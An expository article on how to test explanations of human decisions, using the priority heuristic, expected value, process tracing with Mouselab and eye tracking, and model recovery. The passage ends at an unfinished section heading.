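# Validating explanations of decisions by process tracing and intervention

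## Why predicting a choice does not explain it

Psychologists and economists build models of choice that make predictions from a description of the options, such as sums of money and the chances of winning them. A model may predict which option a person will take, or what percentage of people will take it. Researchers then compare the predictions with the choices people made. How closely they match is the model's outcome fit, which is usually the first score researchers use to rank models.

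Predicting people's choices accurately does not show how they made them, because two models can predict the same choices but describe quite different ways of reaching them. *The role of process data in the development and testing* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) divides theories of decision making into as-if models and process models. An as-if model is meant only to predict that people choose as if they followed its formula, whatever goes on in their heads. A process model also specifies the steps that lead from the information to the choice, so it can be right about the choice and wrong about the steps.

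Checking the steps that an explanation proposes takes more evidence than how well it predicts choices. Process data record what happens before the choice, such as which figures a person looks at and in what order, how long the person takes, and what the person says while thinking aloud. An intervention changes one proposed cause from outside while holding the others fixed, to test whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. On the interventionist theory of causes, a cause is just something that would make a difference if changed in this way. A bank that wants to forecast how many customers will accept a loan may need only accurate predictions, but a regulator who wonders whether printing the fees in larger type would change customers' minds needs to know whether they use the fees at all.

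### Three claims about one decision

Suppose a shopper buys the more expensive of two cameras. Someone might have predicted the purchase and might offer a sensible reason for it, such as the shopper's concern for picture quality. But that concern may not have caused the purchase. The shopper may have picked the camera because it was at eye level, without ever comparing the pictures.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates these claims into decision prediction, rationale generation and decision explanation, and asks what evidence each needs. Accuracy on choices the model has not seen supports the claim that it can predict decisions. Readers' judgements that an account is coherent and psychologically informed support the claim that the model has generated a plausible rationale. Wang asks for evidence of explanation that a mere storyteller could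 not match and that connects the account to something specific that shaped the decision. Wang writes about language models, but the distinction also applies to a psychologist or to the shopper.

A system can predict choices accurately and give plausible reasons for them without explaining them. Wang illustrates this with a system that combines a predictor, which gets the choice right from statistical regularities, and a narrator, which then attaches a persuasive reason to it. Such a system would score well on accuracy and plausibility, but its reasons could all be rationalisations, meaning plausible reasons that do not reflect what produced the choice.

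### Two rules that agree, and then do not

The oldest formal rule for choosing between gambles goes back to the summer of 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters about gambling problems. It tells the chooser to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total, its expected value:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Daniel Bernoulli later replaced the sums of money with their subjective worth, or utility. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaced the probabilities with decision weights, which can be larger than the probability when the chance is small. Both theories still multiply the value of each outcome by its probability or decision weight and add the results.

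Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a rule with no multiplying or adding in it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gets by on part of the information. For gambles with two possible gains, theirs runs as follows:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, stop and take the option with the higher minimum. (The tenth is rounded to the nearest "prominent" number: 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on.)
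2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 0.1, stop and take the option whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise take the option with the higher maximum gain.

They based this order partly on a small experiment with 41 students. When two gambles had the same minimum gain, the students chose the one less likely to pay that minimum 81% of the time on average, although the other gamble had the bigger prize.

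Suppose a person is choosing between option A, which pays $26 for sure, and option B, which pays $25 with probability 0.8 and $60 with probability 0.2. Then the $60 drops to $28 and nothing else changes.

| | Top prize $60 | Top prize $28 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of A | $26 | $26 |
| Expected value of B | $32 | $25.60 |
| **Choice by expected value** | **B** | **A** |
| Gap between minimum gains | $1 (threshold $5) | $1 (threshold $2) |
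| Gap between their probabilities | 0.2 (threshold 0.1) | 0.2 (threshold 0.1) |
| **Choice by priority heuristic** | **B** | **B** |

With a top prize of $60, both rules lead to B, so the choice doesn't show which rule a person followed. At $28, the rules lead to different choices. Expected value favors the other option when the top prize falls below $30, whereas the heuristic stops at the probabilities in both cases and so still gives B. An experimenter who used only top prizes of $35, $45 and $60 could run thousands of trials without learning which rule people follow.

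Even in the $28 version, choosing B shows only that a person departed from expected value, not that they used the heuristic. Someone who multiplies and adds, but treats the 0.2 chance of the larger prize as if it were more than one in three, will also choose B, because 25 + 3w exceeds 26 when the weight w is above one third. Distinguishing that person from someone using the heuristic requires either more choices, selected for the purpose, or evidence about the steps they took to decide.

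The steps differ, but less than the rules suggest. Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people first read through all the figures once, and the largest gain sets the threshold in the first comparison. A record showing that someone looked at the $60 would therefore not count against the heuristic. The steps differ after reading, when the person either combines each payoff with its probability or compares the two minimums, then the two probabilities, and stops.

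The heuristic predicted 87% of the majority choices in 260 problems from four earlier studies. Cumulative prospect theory, the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's model, predicted 77%, and two other elaborations of expected utility theory predicted 79% and 69%. Brandstätter and colleagues also tested the heuristic on process data. If people stop at the first good enough reason, they should take longer over problems that require three comparisons than over problems that require one. The 121 students in the test did take longer. For gambles with two outcomes, the median time was 10.1 seconds when the problem required three comparisons and 9.3 seconds when it required one. For gambles with five outcomes, the medians were 11.8 and 10.3 seconds.

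That result is encouraging for the heuristic, but other rules might also produce it. When two comparisons fail to settle a choice, the options are similar in those two respects, and people may well take longer to choose between similar options whatever rule they use. Later studies of how people search for the figures did not bear out the predicted steps, even though the predictions about choices held up (Jarecki, Tan and Jenny, 2020, *A framework for building cognitive process models*).

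### What a good fit is worth

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that a close match between theory and data is weak evidence for the theory by itself. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely they were to begin with. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, they argued more bluntly that a fit means something only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit.

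The gambling models show why each piece of information matters. Theories differ a good deal in how many outcomes they rule out. For a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, expected utility theory predicts only that the answer to one choice fixes the answer to the other. The priority heuristic predicts which option people will take in both, so it had more chances to be wrong, and its success there counts for more. A good fit counts for less when a theory has adjustable parameters. Cumulative prospect theory has five. When Brandstätter and colleagues fitted them to a set of 100 randomly drawn gambles, the theory matched 99% of the majority choices in that set. With parameters taken from two other sets of problems, it predicted 89% and 75% of them.

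The heuristic correctly predicted nine of ten majority preferences in an older experiment by Tversky. The one it missed was a majority of only 51%, so either a hit or a miss there would be little evidence about the heuristic. The likelihood of other results depends on which problems the experimenter picks. For example, no answer to the problems with top prizes above $30 could have favoured one rule over the other.

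One problem is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit chance features of one sample along with its real pattern. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, give an example with 50 people and 20 predictors that are unrelated to each other and each correlated only 0.1 with the outcome. A regression fitted to those people appears, on average, to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, but the same equation accounts for only 2% in new people. Pitt and Myung (2002), in *When a good fit can be bad*, concluded that researchers should select models for how well they generalise to new data rather than how closely they fit the data in hand.

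That advice deals with overfitting, but it does not help a researcher choose between two rules that make the same predictions. If every problem in a study has a top prize above $30, then so does every problem the researcher sets aside for testing, and both rules will pass with the same score.

Rankings by fit can also reverse when the problems change. Brandstätter and colleagues sorted 450 further problems by how far apart the two gambles' expected values were. When the values were nearly equal, the heuristic predicted choices better than every rival, by at least 16 percentage points. When one gamble was worth on average almost six times the other, the heuristic was barely better than chance, and plain expected value predicted about as well as any of its elaborations. They take this to mean that people use the heuristic only for difficult choices. They may be right, but the accuracy figures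 would look much the same if people used another procedure that gives similar results when the options are close.

### The case for putting prediction first

Many researchers see no fault in a model that leaves out the steps of the decision. The classic defence comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who considered an expert billiard player in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). One can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he makes them as if he knew the complicated formulas for the best shot. Friedman argued that we can be confident in this hypothesis without believing that the player does the calculations, because a player who could not somehow reach the same results would not be an expert.

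A critic writing in Evonomics, an economics magazine, objected that the analogy "tells us nothing about billiard players". Friedman could reply that he was interested in the shots. A harder problem for him is that his argument depends on selection. Bad players drop out of the ranks of experts, and perhaps badly run firms drop out of markets, but no similar process removes people who prefer a gamble worth $25.60 to a sure $26. For ordinary choices, only the data can support the as-if hypothesis, so the questions of Roberts and Pashler apply in full.

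*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* observes that a model always entails its own assumptions. If a model assumes that people multiply payoffs by probabilities, it also predicts that they do, and this prediction is false if they do not. The as-if reading avoids this problem by limiting the model's scope, the range of cases on which anyone may test it, to the choices themselves. This restriction is legitimate, but a researcher who adopts it cannot then cite the same choices as evidence that people multiply.

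Yarkoni and Westfall defend prediction on other grounds, though their ultimate goal is explanation. They complain that psychology has accumulated intricate theories of mechanism with little or unknown power to predict what people will do. *Putting Psychology to the Test* (2021) similarly argues that a psychologist can misread a standard statistical test for an entire career without visible consequences, whereas a civil engineer's miscalculation brings down a bridge. Predicting new data would provide the missing correction.

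Yarkoni and Westfall also argue on statistical grounds that the model closest to the true process is not always the best predictor. A correct but complex model has many quantities to estimate, and those estimates vary widely between small, noisy samples. A simpler, wrong model errs consistently in one direction, but its estimates vary less, so its total error can be smaller. Researchers must therefore decide whether to put explanation or prediction first, and Yarkoni and Westfall think they should choose prediction in a great many cases.

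Predictive models can still help explain choices. One method is to remove a group of variables and measure how much accuracy falls. In a study of binge drinking among adolescents, personal history was much more useful for prediction than biological measures. Another method is to treat the performance of the best available predictor as a ceiling on accuracy. If a large neural network predicts choices far better than a simple theory does, the theory is missing something. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) recommends using models trained on the results of psychological experiments in this way, because the comparison shows where an existing theory falls short. The paper also states that predicting choices, however accurately, does not explain the processes behind them.

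In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) accepts the statistics but draws the opposite lesson. If a wrong model can predict better than the right one, then better predictions are poor evidence that a model is right. Many predictive methods introduce errors deliberately. The lasso, a popular form of regression, sets weak effects to zero to make its predictions more stable, so it tends to return a short list of causes whether or not the true list is short. A variable can also predict better than others merely because researchers measured it more precisely. The binge-drinking result could therefore mean that personal history matters more than biology, or only that it is easier to measure well.

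Different models trained on the same data can also predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations. Yarkoni and Westfall had noticed this too, and took it as a reason to be wary of interpreting any single model. The two sides agree on the facts more than their papers' titles suggest, and differ mostly over whether psychologists should work on prediction or explanation first.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry, about what can be learned when a model fails. They discuss Centaur, a language model further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 experiments. If its predictions had been no better than chance, it would have been unclear whether the fault lay in the training data, the training method or one of the model's 70 billion parameters, and the failure would not have counted against any idea about the mind. A failure of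 the priority heuristic, by contrast, is easy to locate. Offered 88 points with probability 0.74 or 19 points with probability 0.86, most people sensibly took the first, but the heuristic predicts the second because it stops at the 0.12 difference between the probabilities and never compares the prizes. Brandstätter and colleagues could then ask when people do not stop there, which led them to sort problems by expected value.

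A process model still has to predict choices, because if it gets them wrong, there is little reason to believe it has found the steps that led to them. But the argument for prediction does not justify ending the tests once the model predicts the choices correctly.

### Disagreement over what a process model is

The evidence that can count against a model also depends on whether the model is meant to describe the steps of a decision. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people's choices agree with prospect theory, but their recorded thoughts, spoken aloud, show few signs of it, such as mentions of gains and losses from a reference point. They suspect that most researchers would keep the theory and dismiss the recordings. That is fair if the theory is treated as an as-if model, but if it is treated as a process model, they see no reason to give the recordings less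 weight than the choices.

It is therefore important whether a model counts as a process model, but specialists disagree about which ones do. Jarecki and colleagues asked 62 researchers which of 116 cognitive models were process models. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the 0.60 usually considered good. Agreement among professors was only slightly higher, at 0.33. Even so, 51 of the 62 researchers thought process models were important.

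Jarecki and colleagues propose that a process model must have at least one intermediate stage between the information and the choice, and must make testable predictions about that stage. Cumulative prospect theory, as written, does not qualify, because it multiplies transformed payoffs by transformed probabilities without specifying whether the mind transforms the payoffs first, the probabilities first, or both together. Expected value, as set out above, does not qualify either, because its formula does not specify the order in which the mind carries out the operations. To compare it properly with the priority heuristic on process data, someone would have to add that order: reading a payoff, reading its probability, multiplying the two, remembering the product, and moving on to the next payoff.

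They also require that the intermediate stage should not depend on the choice it is supposed to produce. In the earlier example, the person takes B when the top prize is $28. An analyst who assumes that the person multiplies and adds can infer from that choice that the 0.2 chance carried a weight above one third. If the analyst then gives the inflated weight as the reason for the choice, the explanation is circular, because the choice was the only evidence for the weight. Brandstätter and colleagues make the same objection to the claim that people overweight small probabilities. Researchers observe a pattern of choices and can infer overweighting from it only by assuming that people multiply.

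## Stating an explanation so that evidence can count against it

To avoid circular explanations, researchers must say in advance what an explanation is about and what they would expect to see if it were wrong. Wang proposes a four-part standard. Researchers must name the explanatory target (what the explanation claims to identify), show that the evidence favours their account over weaker rivals, use evidence that suits the target, and limit the claim to the cases tested. Wang sets no universal passing score because a measure that suits one target may be useless for another. For example, gaze data can help test a claim about attention in visual choice, but an archive of policy decisions doesn't contain such data.

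### Naming the target

Suppose most people in a study turn down $26 for sure and take the earlier gamble B, which pays $25 with probability 0.8 and $28 with probability 0.2. An explanation of their choice could have any of the six kinds of target that Wang lists.

| Kind of target | Example of a claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or parameter | People treat a 0.2 chance as if it were more than one in three | Check whether the same weight predicts their choices in other gambles with a 0.2 chance |
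| Rule or strategy | People follow the priority heuristic | Offer gambles for which the heuristic and its closest rivals lead to different choices |
| Information use | People rely on the probabilities | Hide the probabilities and see whether choices change |
| Process | People compare the minimum gains before the probabilities | Record the order in which they look up the figures |
| Contextual cause | Time pressure pushes people towards B | Give a deadline to half of them, picked at random |
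| Population structure | Some people multiply and add, and others use the heuristic | Give each person many gambles and check whether people fall into separate groups |

Several of these claims could be true at once. For instance, people might use the heuristic only when they are short of time. Wang accepts explanations with several targets if the researcher says whether they compete, act together, form steps in one chain or apply to different people. Otherwise, adding psychological terms only makes an explanation harder to refute. Someone who attributes a choice to loss aversion, attention and social norms can claim success whichever later fits the data.

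### The assumption that links a hidden step to a record

Researchers can't observe a person weighing a probability, so they need a linking assumption that connects this hidden step to something they can record, such as how often the person looks at the number. The prediction about the record then follows from the explanation and the linking assumption together. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* compares this difficulty to the history of the thermometer. To read a temperature from a column of liquid, people had to know how the liquid expands with heat, and they could not measure that without a thermometer.

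One popular linking assumption is that fast choices are intuitive and slow choices are deliberate. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported that people who decided quickly in a cooperation game gave more to their group, and inferred that people are intuitively cooperative. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, repeated the game with different payoffs. Each of 175 people decided three times how many of 40 units to share in a group of four. Every unit shared paid each member 0.3 units in one version, 0.5 in another and 0.9 in the third.

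At 0.3, the faster half of the players gave 14% of their units and the slower half gave 38%. At 0.5, the difference was small enough to be chance. At 0.9, the faster half gave 70% and the slower half gave 58%. If speed revealed intuition, people would be intuitively selfish at 0.3 and intuitively generous at 0.9. Krajbich and colleagues' simpler explanation is that people choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, and sharing is a much better deal at 0.9.

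This result counts against the linking assumption, but Krajbich and colleagues point out that people may still lean towards cooperation. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Commentary*, agree that speed does not show which answers are intuitive, but defend other theories that distinguish intuition from deliberation. They cite an experiment in which people judged someone's occupation from a stereotyped description and from statistics about the group the person came from. People took about five seconds longer to give the stereotyped answer when the statistics conflicted with it. The experiment compares problems with and without this conflict, so researchers don't have to label either answer as intuitive. However, Pennycook and colleagues concede that strength of preference could also explain the delay.

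How often people look at a figure has turned out to be a poor guide to how much weight they give it. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013), 40 students chose between gambles on a screen that hid each figure until they clicked on it. The researchers assumed that people read every figure once and then look again at the ones they compare. When the priority heuristic stops after comparing the minimum outcomes, 40% of looks should therefore go to the minimums and 20% to the maximums. The students gave 28.8% of their looks to the minimums and 28.2% to the maximums.

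Those results seem to count against the heuristic, but the number of looks didn't fit the rival theory well either. On ten predictions about which figures people would look at more, the data favoured the heuristic three times, multiplying and adding twice, and neither five times. Further analysis showed that the number of looks depended mostly on how similar the two gambles were. Pachur and colleagues concluded that the number of looks has little, if anything, to do with how much weight people give a figure.

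A researcher could save any theory by blaming the linking assumption, so the assumption needs a separate test. Researchers can do this by recording people while they follow a known strategy. Pachur and colleagues cite a study by Su and colleagues in which people who weighed and added looked at all the figures equally often.

The linking assumption sometimes determines which theory the data support. In *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, Johnson (2008) objected to the priority heuristic because people often moved between a payoff and its probability, as they would if they were multiplying the two. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied in *Postscript* by calculating how common such moves should be under each theory. The expected frequency depends on whether people are assumed to read all the figures before they start to decide.

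| Expected share of moves between a payoff and its probability | Heuristic, one comparison | Heuristic, two comparisons | Heuristic, three comparisons | Multiplying and adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding only | 0% | 33% | 20% | 57% |
| Reading everything, then deciding | 50% | 50% | 42% | 57% |

In problems that the heuristic settles with one comparison, Pachur and colleagues found that 36% of moves were of this kind. Assuming that people read everything first, they predicted 50% for the heuristic and 57% for multiplying and adding, so the result was closer to the heuristic. Without that assumption, the heuristic's prediction would have been 0%, and the result would have been closer to multiplying and adding. Brandstätter and colleagues combined reading and deciding because the records don't clearly show where one ends and the other begins. That is a fair reason, but it means that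 these data support the heuristic only if people do read everything first.

### Choosing evidence on which the rivals differ

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one account over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation under account 1 ÷ probability of the observation under account 2

Suppose two accounts both give a probability of 0.9 that a person will choose B. If the person chooses B, the ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the choice doesn't favor either account. Now suppose a certain search pattern has a probability of 0.8 under account 1 and 0.2 under account 2. If the pattern appears, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A researcher who began by thinking the accounts equally likely should now consider account 1 four times as likely as account 2, which is a probability of 0.8 if one of them must be true. If the pattern doesn't appear,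 the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, and the researcher should instead consider account 2 four times as likely as account 1.

Doubt about the linking assumption shrinks the ratio. Suppose there is an even chance that search is unrelated to how people decide, in which case the pattern appears half the time under either account. The overall probability of the pattern is then 0.65 under account 1 and 0.35 under account 2, and the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9.

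The ratio also depends on which rival explanations the researcher considers. In the experiment by Pachur and colleagues, multiplying and adding predicted the number of looks at each figure with a smaller average error than the heuristic (9.8 against 12.5 percentage points). But multiplying and adding predicts the same number of looks at every figure, and so does clicking at random, so the looks gave no reason to think that people were doing the first rather than the second.

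Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues note that carefully chosen problems can separate models that fit the same choice. To tell someone who gives too much weight to the 0.2 chance in gamble B from someone who uses the priority heuristic, an experimenter could offer a choice between $10 for sure and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of $40 and otherwise nothing. A person who treats 0.2 as more than one third values this gamble at over $13 and takes it. A person using the heuristic sees that the minimum gains differ by $10, more than the $5 threshold, and takes the sure $10.

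Even this choice is not conclusive, because the $13 figure is correct only if $40 is worth four times as much to the person as $10. Someone who values money by its square root and gives the 0.2 chance a weight of 0.4 would take B in the earlier choice and the sure $10 in this one. An experimenter would need more gambles, with different amounts, to tell that person from a user of the heuristic. *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?* reports three studies using problems for which the heuristic and cumulative prospect theory make different predictions. People's choices, decision times and searches all conflicted with the heuristic.

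Researchers also need to calculate the number each rival explanation predicts. Some had divided the number of moves between a payoff and its probability by the number of moves between corresponding figures in two gambles. They took any ratio above 1 as a sign that people were multiplying payoffs by probabilities. Brandstätter and colleagues calculated that people who multiply should have a ratio of 4 and people who compare the gambles figure by figure should have a ratio of 0.5. A group split evenly between them would average 2.25. An average of 1.5 would therefore suggest that about 70% of the group were comparing, though the earlier researchers would have counted it as evidence of multiplying.

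For Wang, the rivals should also include a storyteller who knows what the person chose and gives a reason that fits. A researcher can withhold the choice from the storyteller or report the opposite choice. If the storyteller explains the opposite choice just as persuasively, persuasiveness has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

### Testing the method on known decision makers

Even when two accounts make different predictions, the planned experiment may be too short or too noisy to show the difference. A recovery test checks this by applying the method to simulated decision makers whose mechanism the researcher knows. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, demonstrate this test with a task in which people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn which gives points more often. One machine gives 1 point with probability 0.2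 and the other with probability 0.8.

In a common model of this task, a person keeps an estimate of each machine's value, Q, and updates it after each result, r:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a win on a machine valued at 0.5 raises its value to 0.55. A second parameter, β, sets how consistently the person picks the machine with the higher value:

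probability of choosing machine 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

When β is 0, the person chooses at random.

Parameter recovery checks whether the method can estimate such quantities:

1. Pick values for α and β.
2. Simulate a person with those values doing the whole task.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices, as if they came from a real person.
4. Compare the estimates with the values from step 1, and repeat with new values.

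Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times, with 1,000 choices each time. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values, and estimates of β were most accurate when β was between 1 and 10. Estimates of α were also worse when β was outside this range. Large values of β are hard to tell apart because, once the person has learned the machines' values, someone with a β of 10 picks the better machine 99.8% of the time and someone with a β of 20 almost always does, so their choices look the same.

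Leaving out a cause that seems unimportant can also make the estimates less accurate. When Wilson and Collins simulated people who favored the machine on one side, they recovered α and β much more accurately after adding that preference to the fitted model.

*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* reports good or excellent recovery for most parameters. But for one measure of reward sensitivity, the correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.46. True differences would account for only about a fifth of the variation in the estimates, so a researcher should hesitate to relate that measure to people's symptoms.

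Model recovery checks whether the method can identify the model that generated the data. Wilson and Collins simulated data from five models of the slot-machine task: choosing at random, staying after a win and switching after a loss, learning values as above, repeating recent choices, and a mixture of learning and repeating. They fitted all five models to each simulated dataset and recorded which had the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises each extra parameter.

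The results go into a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each model that produced data and a column for each model the method could select. If the method worked perfectly, it would always select the model that produced the data. In a version with noisy choices, the method selected the random model for all of the data that model produced, but selected the mixture for only 30% of the mixture's data.

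A win for the mixture is more trustworthy than a win for the random model. For every 100 data sets from each model, the random model won on all 100 of its own and on about 85 from the other models. If all five models were equally likely beforehand and the random model wins on a real person's data, it has only a 54% probability of being the right one. The mixture hardly ever won on other models' data, so its probability after a win is 97%.

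This problem has affected a debate about whether memory for an object's colour is all-or-none or varies in precision. An influential 2008 study favoured the all-or-none theory. In *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024) simulated data from the best model of each kind, using parameters estimated from the study's participants, and scored the models with BIC.

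| Model that produced the data | All-or-none model wins | Varying-precision model wins |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-none | 97% | 3% |
| Varying precision | 74% | 26% |

The all-or-none model usually won whichever model had produced the data. It won 97% of the time when it had produced the data itself and 74% of the time when its rival had. Its victory therefore supports it with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 (0.97 ÷ 0.74), whereas a victory for its rival would have supported the rival with a ratio of almost 9. When Robinson and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same number of parameters, the models fitted the 2008 data equally well. A later experiment, with 2,400 trials for each of 20 people, distinguished between them and favoured varying precision.

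A failed recovery test means that this experiment, analysed in this way, cannot support a choice between the models, but it does not refute either one. The cause may be a mistake in the code, too few trials or an unsuitable penalty for extra parameters. The models may also behave too similarly in the task, as the priority heuristic and expected value do when the top prize in the first gamble is always above $30. The experimenter can find that problem by simulation before recruiting anyone. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* describes a less obvious failure, involving models of mood that give different weights to good and bad results. Even when the ratings simulated from these models had no noise, the comparison favoured a simpler model that weights both equally.

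A recovery test is a best case, because the simulated people follow one of the candidate models exactly and real people probably don't. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating the winning model and checking that it behaves like the people it is meant to describe. In one task they describe, the better option changes partway through. A model that repeats past choices fitted a learner's data better than a model that responds to wins and losses. But the repeating model ignores rewards, so it never learned to switch when run on its own.

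### Evidence from archives, and the limits of a claim

Many important decisions happen outside laboratories, and the only record may be an archive. For these cases, Wang suggests other sources of evidence, including natural experiments and negative controls. In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control changes the proposed cause for some people and not for others. Suppose that one region requires banks to print loan fees in larger type and a neighbouring region does not. If fewer customers then accept expensive loans only in the first region, this is evidence that customers take fees into account when they can see them easily.

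A negative control is a comparison in which the proposed cause should make no difference. For example, printing fees in larger type should not affect decisions about loans that have no fees. If customers in the first region also turn down no-fee loans more often, something else has probably changed, such as the local economy. Wang thinks archival data without some independent source of variation like this will often support only a hypothesis about why people decided as they did.

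The claim should cover only the kind of task and people that the researcher tested. If Krajbich and colleagues had run only the version of their game that paid 0.9, they would have found that quick deciders are generous, but changing only the payoff would have reversed the finding. In a second experiment by Pachur and colleagues, people seemed to rely more on the priority heuristic when the gambles had similar expected values, and to make more trade-offs when one gamble was clearly better. An explanation of the difficult choices would have been wrong about the easy ones, even though the same people made both.

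## Recording what people look at before they choose

People can't use information they haven't seen, so tests of how people decide often start with what they look at. Researchers can hide the information and record which pieces people uncover, or show all of it and track their eye movements.

### Envelopes, boxes and eye trackers

In 1976 the psychologist John Payne pioneered the use of information boards to study decisions. An information board is a grid with the options along one side and their attributes, such as price, along the other. In the original version, each cell held an envelope with a card inside, and people opened whichever envelopes they liked. The researcher recorded the order in which they opened the envelopes and how often they opened each one (Yıldırım and Taşabat, 2019, *Dynamic MouselabWEB*).

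Mouselab, the computer version, hides each figure behind a box on the screen. The box opens when the mouse pointer moves over it and closes when the pointer leaves, so people see only one figure at a time. The program records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. Researchers have varied this design, which affects what the program records. In the experiments by Pachur and colleagues, people had to hold down the mouse button to keep a box open. In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008) asked 37 students to choose between mobile phones. Each cell stayed open once a student had clicked on it, so the program could record only the first look at each figure.

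An eye tracker usually films the reflection of light from the cornea, at the front of the eye, and uses it to calculate where on the screen the person is looking. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, called a fixation, and then jump to the next. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, used a tracker that took 1,000 readings a second. Its average error was between a quarter and half a degree, or roughly 4 to 7 millimetres on a screen 85 centimetres away. They placed the numbers about 10 centimetres apart because people can sometimes read a number slightly to one side of where they are looking, and the tracker would not record that they had read it.

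*Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) compares methods by their time resolution (how often they can take a measurement) and their distortion risk (how much they may change the decision they record). People may behave differently because they know they are on camera, because the layout suggests a strategy, or because a laboratory is an odd place to make a decision. For most methods, researchers have not systematically studied how large these effects are.

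Mouselab has coarser time resolution than eye tracking because people must move the mouse before they can read each figure. This effort may discourage second looks, and critics have suggested that it encourages more deliberate thinking. Eye tracking is closer to ordinary reading, but some people's eyes can't be tracked. Stewart and colleagues had to send away five people for this reason.

It is unclear how much the choice between Mouselab and eye tracking matters. Reisen and colleagues compared the two in a second experiment and found only minor differences. In 2008, Brandstätter and colleagues argued that the methods differ systematically, with people comparing gambles figure by figure less often in Mouselab than in eye-tracking studies, and cited a 1996 comparison in support. In 2013, Pachur and colleagues, a group that includes the three researchers who proposed the priority heuristic,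 cited the same comparison as evidence of little systematic difference.

Both methods also let the researcher decide what information is available. In some studies, people receive only a bare description of a decision and have to ask for any other information. According to a 2011 review by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, they often don't ask about probabilities and instead look for ways to control what happens. A screen that shows a probability beside every prize may therefore lead people to consider probabilities they would otherwise ignore.

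### Turning the record into numbers

The simplest measures are how many times a person looks at a figure (frequency) and how long the looks last (duration). Researchers also use the order of the looks and count transitions, which are moves from one figure to the next. An option-wise transition stays within one option, such as a move from a gamble's top prize to the probability of winning it. An attribute-wise transition goes to the same attribute of another option, such as a move from one gamble's top prize to the other's. People who multiply and add should make mostly option-wise transitions, while people who compare gambles figure by figure should make more attribute-wise ones.

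Payne combined the two counts into a search index:

search index = (option-wise − attribute-wise) ÷ (option-wise + attribute-wise)

The index runs from −1, when all of these transitions are attribute-wise, to 1, when all are option-wise. Someone who makes 30 option-wise and 10 attribute-wise transitions scores (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.5, which looks like a clear preference for searching by option.

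Böckenholt and Hynan objected in 1994 that this index ignores the number of options and attributes on the screen. If there are two gambles with four figures each, a person can move from any figure to seven others. Three belong to the same gamble, one is the matching figure in the other gamble, and three differ in both gamble and attribute. Someone who clicks at random will therefore make about three option-wise transitions for every attribute-wise one, and score about 0.5 without any strategy.

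Their corrected index, which Pachur and colleagues used, is:

SM = √N × [(GR ÷ N)(n₁ − n₂) − (R − G)] ÷ √[G²(R − 1) + R²(G − 1)]

Here G is the number of options, R is the number of attributes, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of option-wise and attribute-wise transitions, and N is the total number of transitions. Subtracting R − G removes the advantage that option-wise transitions have by chance when there are more attributes than options. The rest of the formula scales the result so that random search gives values around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.

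Suppose the person who made 30 option-wise and 10 attribute-wise transitions also made 30 that were neither. If the choice was between two gambles with four figures each, SM is 0.45, about what random clicking would produce. With four options and four attributes, the same counts give an SM of 3.9, which random clicking would be very unlikely to produce.

An average index can hide differences between people, such as whether they search by option or by attribute. *(Re)Visiting the Decision Factory*, a chapter on the web version of Mouselab, lists understanding such differences as one of the main advantages of process data. The eye-tracking study *The formation of preference in risky choice* (2019) found no reliable difference, on average, between how often people looked at amounts of money and at probabilities. But the people who looked more at the amounts chose the riskier gambles more often,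 with a correlation of 0.48.

### The dispute over the priority heuristic

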